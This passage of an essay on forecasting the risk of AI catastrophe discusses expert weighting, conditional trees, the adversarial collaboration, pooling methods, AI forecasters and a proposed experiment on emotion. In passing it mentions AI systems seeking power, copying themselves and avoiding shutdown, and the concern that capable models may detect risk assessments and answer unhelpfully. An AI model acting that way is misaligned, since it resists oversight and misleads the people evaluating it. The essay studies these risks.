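Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgment, is known for weighting experts by their performance. Experts answer the questions of interest and also some test questions whose answers the researcher knows or will soon learn. The final forecast gives more weight to experts whose ranges on the test questions are narrow and contain the true answer about as often as their stated confidence implies.

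In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) found in data from several fields that a few experts' single-number forecasts were so far off that adding experts could make the average worse. Pooling whole probability distributions avoided this problem, and weighting by measured performance improved the results further.

One extreme answer can distort an average of odds written as "1 in N" more than an average of probabilities, because a probability can't exceed 100%. If three people put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in a trillion, averaging the values of N gives about 1 in 333 billion, a result the two higher estimates barely affect. Averaging the probabilities gives 3.7%.

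A more basic problem with performance weighting is that nobody knows which checkable questions would identify people who are good at judging the risk of AI catastrophe. In the tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk. Weighting by that accuracy would therefore probably have changed the group's P(doom) very little, and nobody could have told whether the change was an improvement.

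Reciprocal scoring can grade forecasts without knowing the outcome. Forecasters predict what another group of skilled forecasters will say, and the closest predictions win. If the other group is careful and also wants to win, the best way to win should be to work out what a careful person would conclude. The tournament used this method for its questions about the distant future.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for matching another group's forecasts, including its mistakes. If fear has raised everyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10%, a forecaster scores best by predicting 10%. The tournament participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's forecasts, so such people may at least learn from this method how unusual their views are, though not whether they should change them.

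### Conditional trees

Forecasters can look for earlier events that would change their minds about extinction, rather than argue about it directly. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues conducted interviews from 2022 to 2023 with 21 experts, most of them very worried about AI, and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what probability they would give extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

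A question is informative if the answer is likely to move the forecaster a long way. Suppose someone puts extinction at 10%. They give a warning event a 20% chance, and would raise their estimate to 30% if it happened. To be consistent they must lower it to 5% if it doesn't, because

0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 5% = 10%.

The average size of the change is 0.20 × 20 + 0.80 × 5, or eight percentage points. An event that would raise the estimate to 90% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance would move it by less than a fifth of a point on average. McCaslin and colleagues used a more elaborate measure of the same idea. The table gives their results for some of the best questions, as a percentage of the information someone would get by learning outright whether AI causes extinction.

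| Question | Where it came from | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems cut large numbers of people off from money, voting, travel, the internet or housing? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will developers have to spend over $5 million disabling an AI system that seeks power? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Will the effort to align superhuman AI succeed? | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
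| Will a computer pass a famous version of the Turing test? | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |

Among questions that will resolve by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. But only eight people judged the questions, and they did so quickly. Even the best question provided about a sixteenth of the information that a definite answer would.

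Trees could also help detect distortion, though McCaslin and colleagues didn't test this use. Suppose a forecaster writes in January that a large break-in by AI agents would raise their P(doom) from 10% to 15%. When the break-in happens in July, they read about it late at night and say 30%. They should ask what accounts for the other 15 points. They may have a good answer, since real events have details that nobody foresaw. Cotra, for example, could list what had surprised her. If the forecaster can't name anything, fear becomes a more plausible explanation.

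### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute organized one on AI risk in April and May 2023 and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were worried about AI, all of them experts in the subject, and eleven were skeptical, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The typical skeptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31.

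During the project, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. One commenter noticed an exception: the skeptics left out the first point in the worried group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right. Still, if weeks of stating the other side's case changed so little, a few minutes of considering the opposite may not do much to change settled views on AI.

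Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organizers expected a leading crux to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point. This was an average over the possible answers, so a surprising answer could narrow the gap more.

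The groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would be better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

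The institute suggests motivated thinking as one possible reason the groups continued to disagree, along with worldviews that people find hard to put into words. The worried group thought of more intelligent species driving others to extinction, while the skeptics thought of a world that usually changes slowly. Anyone repeating the project could ask participants to rate their awe and dread every week. If these ratings were unrelated to the estimates in both groups, awe and dread would become a much less likely explanation for the disagreement.

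### Three ways to pool the same answers

When forecasters disagree this much, the method of pooling their estimates is important. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 15.2%, and the median is 5%. A third method converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. This geometric mean of odds gives about 4%.

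The table shows how the results change if feelings distort some of the answers.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Fear moves the 20% forecaster to 40% | 19.2% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Reassurance moves the 0.1% forecaster to 0.01% | 15.2% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Fear doubles everyone's odds | 22.3% | 9.5% | 7.8% |

When forecasts are pooled, the most worried forecasters can pull the mean up sharply, while the least worried can pull the geometric mean down. If a single forecaster says 0%, the geometric mean is 0% whatever the others say. The median ignores both extremes, which is useful if they come from panic or complacency but discards information if one of the extreme forecasters knows something the others don't. No pooling method can remove a distortion that all the forecasters share.

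Whether to use the mean or the geometric mean depends on why the forecasters disagree. Someone who thinks that one of the five has the right model, but has no idea which, should use the mean. The 50% forecaster then has a one in five chance of being right, which alone justifies a forecast of at least 10%. Someone who thinks that all five are making noisy guesses at the same number, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low in odds, should prefer the geometric mean. A newspaper could report the same five answers as "experts say 15%" using the mean or "experts say 4%" using the geometric mean. Nobody can check which view is correct for AI catastrophe, so a survey should publish all the individual answers.

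### AI forecasters

AI systems can now forecast short-range events about as well as professionals. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that, in the latest comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system. Combining more systems didn't help, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

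In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own leaderboard. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

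These contests cover events a few months away. A typical Metaculus question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. As with human superforecasters, skill at such questions may not extend to forecasting extinction.

AI systems have one practical advantage for studying P(doom). A researcher can put the same question to a model thousands of times, in percentages and in odds, with and without examples, using separate sessions so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. This would make it easy to measure the effect of wording. Several teams have also built Delphi panels in which language models play different experts. In some of this work, the panels' estimates closely matched those of human experts. Jackson and colleagues call these results promising but note that nobody has established whether the panels are accurate in absolute terms.

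Lack of sleep doesn't affect an AI system's forecasts. But language models learn from human writing, including much that is awestruck or frightened about AI, so they may reproduce any distortion in it. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI is can also be somewhat circular. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable systems may recognize when people are using them to assess risk and give answers that don't serve that purpose.

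### An experiment that would test the whole argument

Nobody has yet shown that awe or fear changes people's estimates of P(doom) when the evidence stays the same. A single experiment could test both whether this happens and whether a given method reduces the effect.

1. Everyone reads the same summary of what AI can do and what has gone wrong with it, then takes a short test on the facts.
2. Researchers randomly assign each person to one of four videos of the same AI system, which emphasize its grandeur, its menace, both or neither without adding any facts.
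3. People rate their awe and their fear separately, several times during the video, so that researchers can distinguish mixed feelings from alternating ones.
4. A random half of each group write down where their feelings came from and whether they learned anything new about AI from the video. The others write about something unrelated.
5. Everyone estimates the chance of the same precisely defined catastrophe by 2100. Half give a percentage first and half give odds first, and then they switch.
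6. Everyone forecasts 20 AI events that will resolve within a year, and takes the test on the facts again.

The four videos and two writing tasks make eight groups. With 565 people in each, or 4,520 in all, the experiment would again have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between any two groups. It would have the same chance of detecting that the writing task completely removed a five-point effect of fear. Detecting that it removed half of that effect would take about 18,000 people. That is a large sample, but *A Multi-Country Test of Brief Reappraisal Interventions on Emotions* (2021) randomly assigned 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions to short exercises or control groups.

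Researchers should decide in advance how they will interpret the results.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Many people who see the neutral video report awe and fear at the same moments | AI evokes mixed feelings without any prompting |
| P(doom) differs between videos, but scores on the facts don't | Feelings changed estimates without new evidence |
| The difference appears in percentages but not in odds | The effect depends on the answer format |
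| The writing task shrinks the difference and improves Brier scores on the 20 events | The task removed an error |
| The writing task shrinks the difference but worsens those scores | The task may have removed a useful signal |

Viewers' P(doom) could still differ between the videos for a good reason, since ominous music might suggest that the filmmakers know of a danger, and viewers could reasonably count that as evidence. Researchers could repeat the experiment with films of storms and mountains, which evoke fear and awe but have nothing to do with AI. If P(doom) rose after viewers watched a storm, they could not justify the change as a response to evidence.

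There aren't enough AI experts willing to take part in an experiment this large. Each expert could instead watch two of the videos, weeks apart and in random order. If the experts' first and second estimates had a correlation of 0.9, about 57 experts would be enough to detect a five-point difference. But they would probably remember their first estimate, and some would repeat it to seem consistent. An event between the two sessions, like the Hugging Face break-in, could also change their estimates more than either video would.
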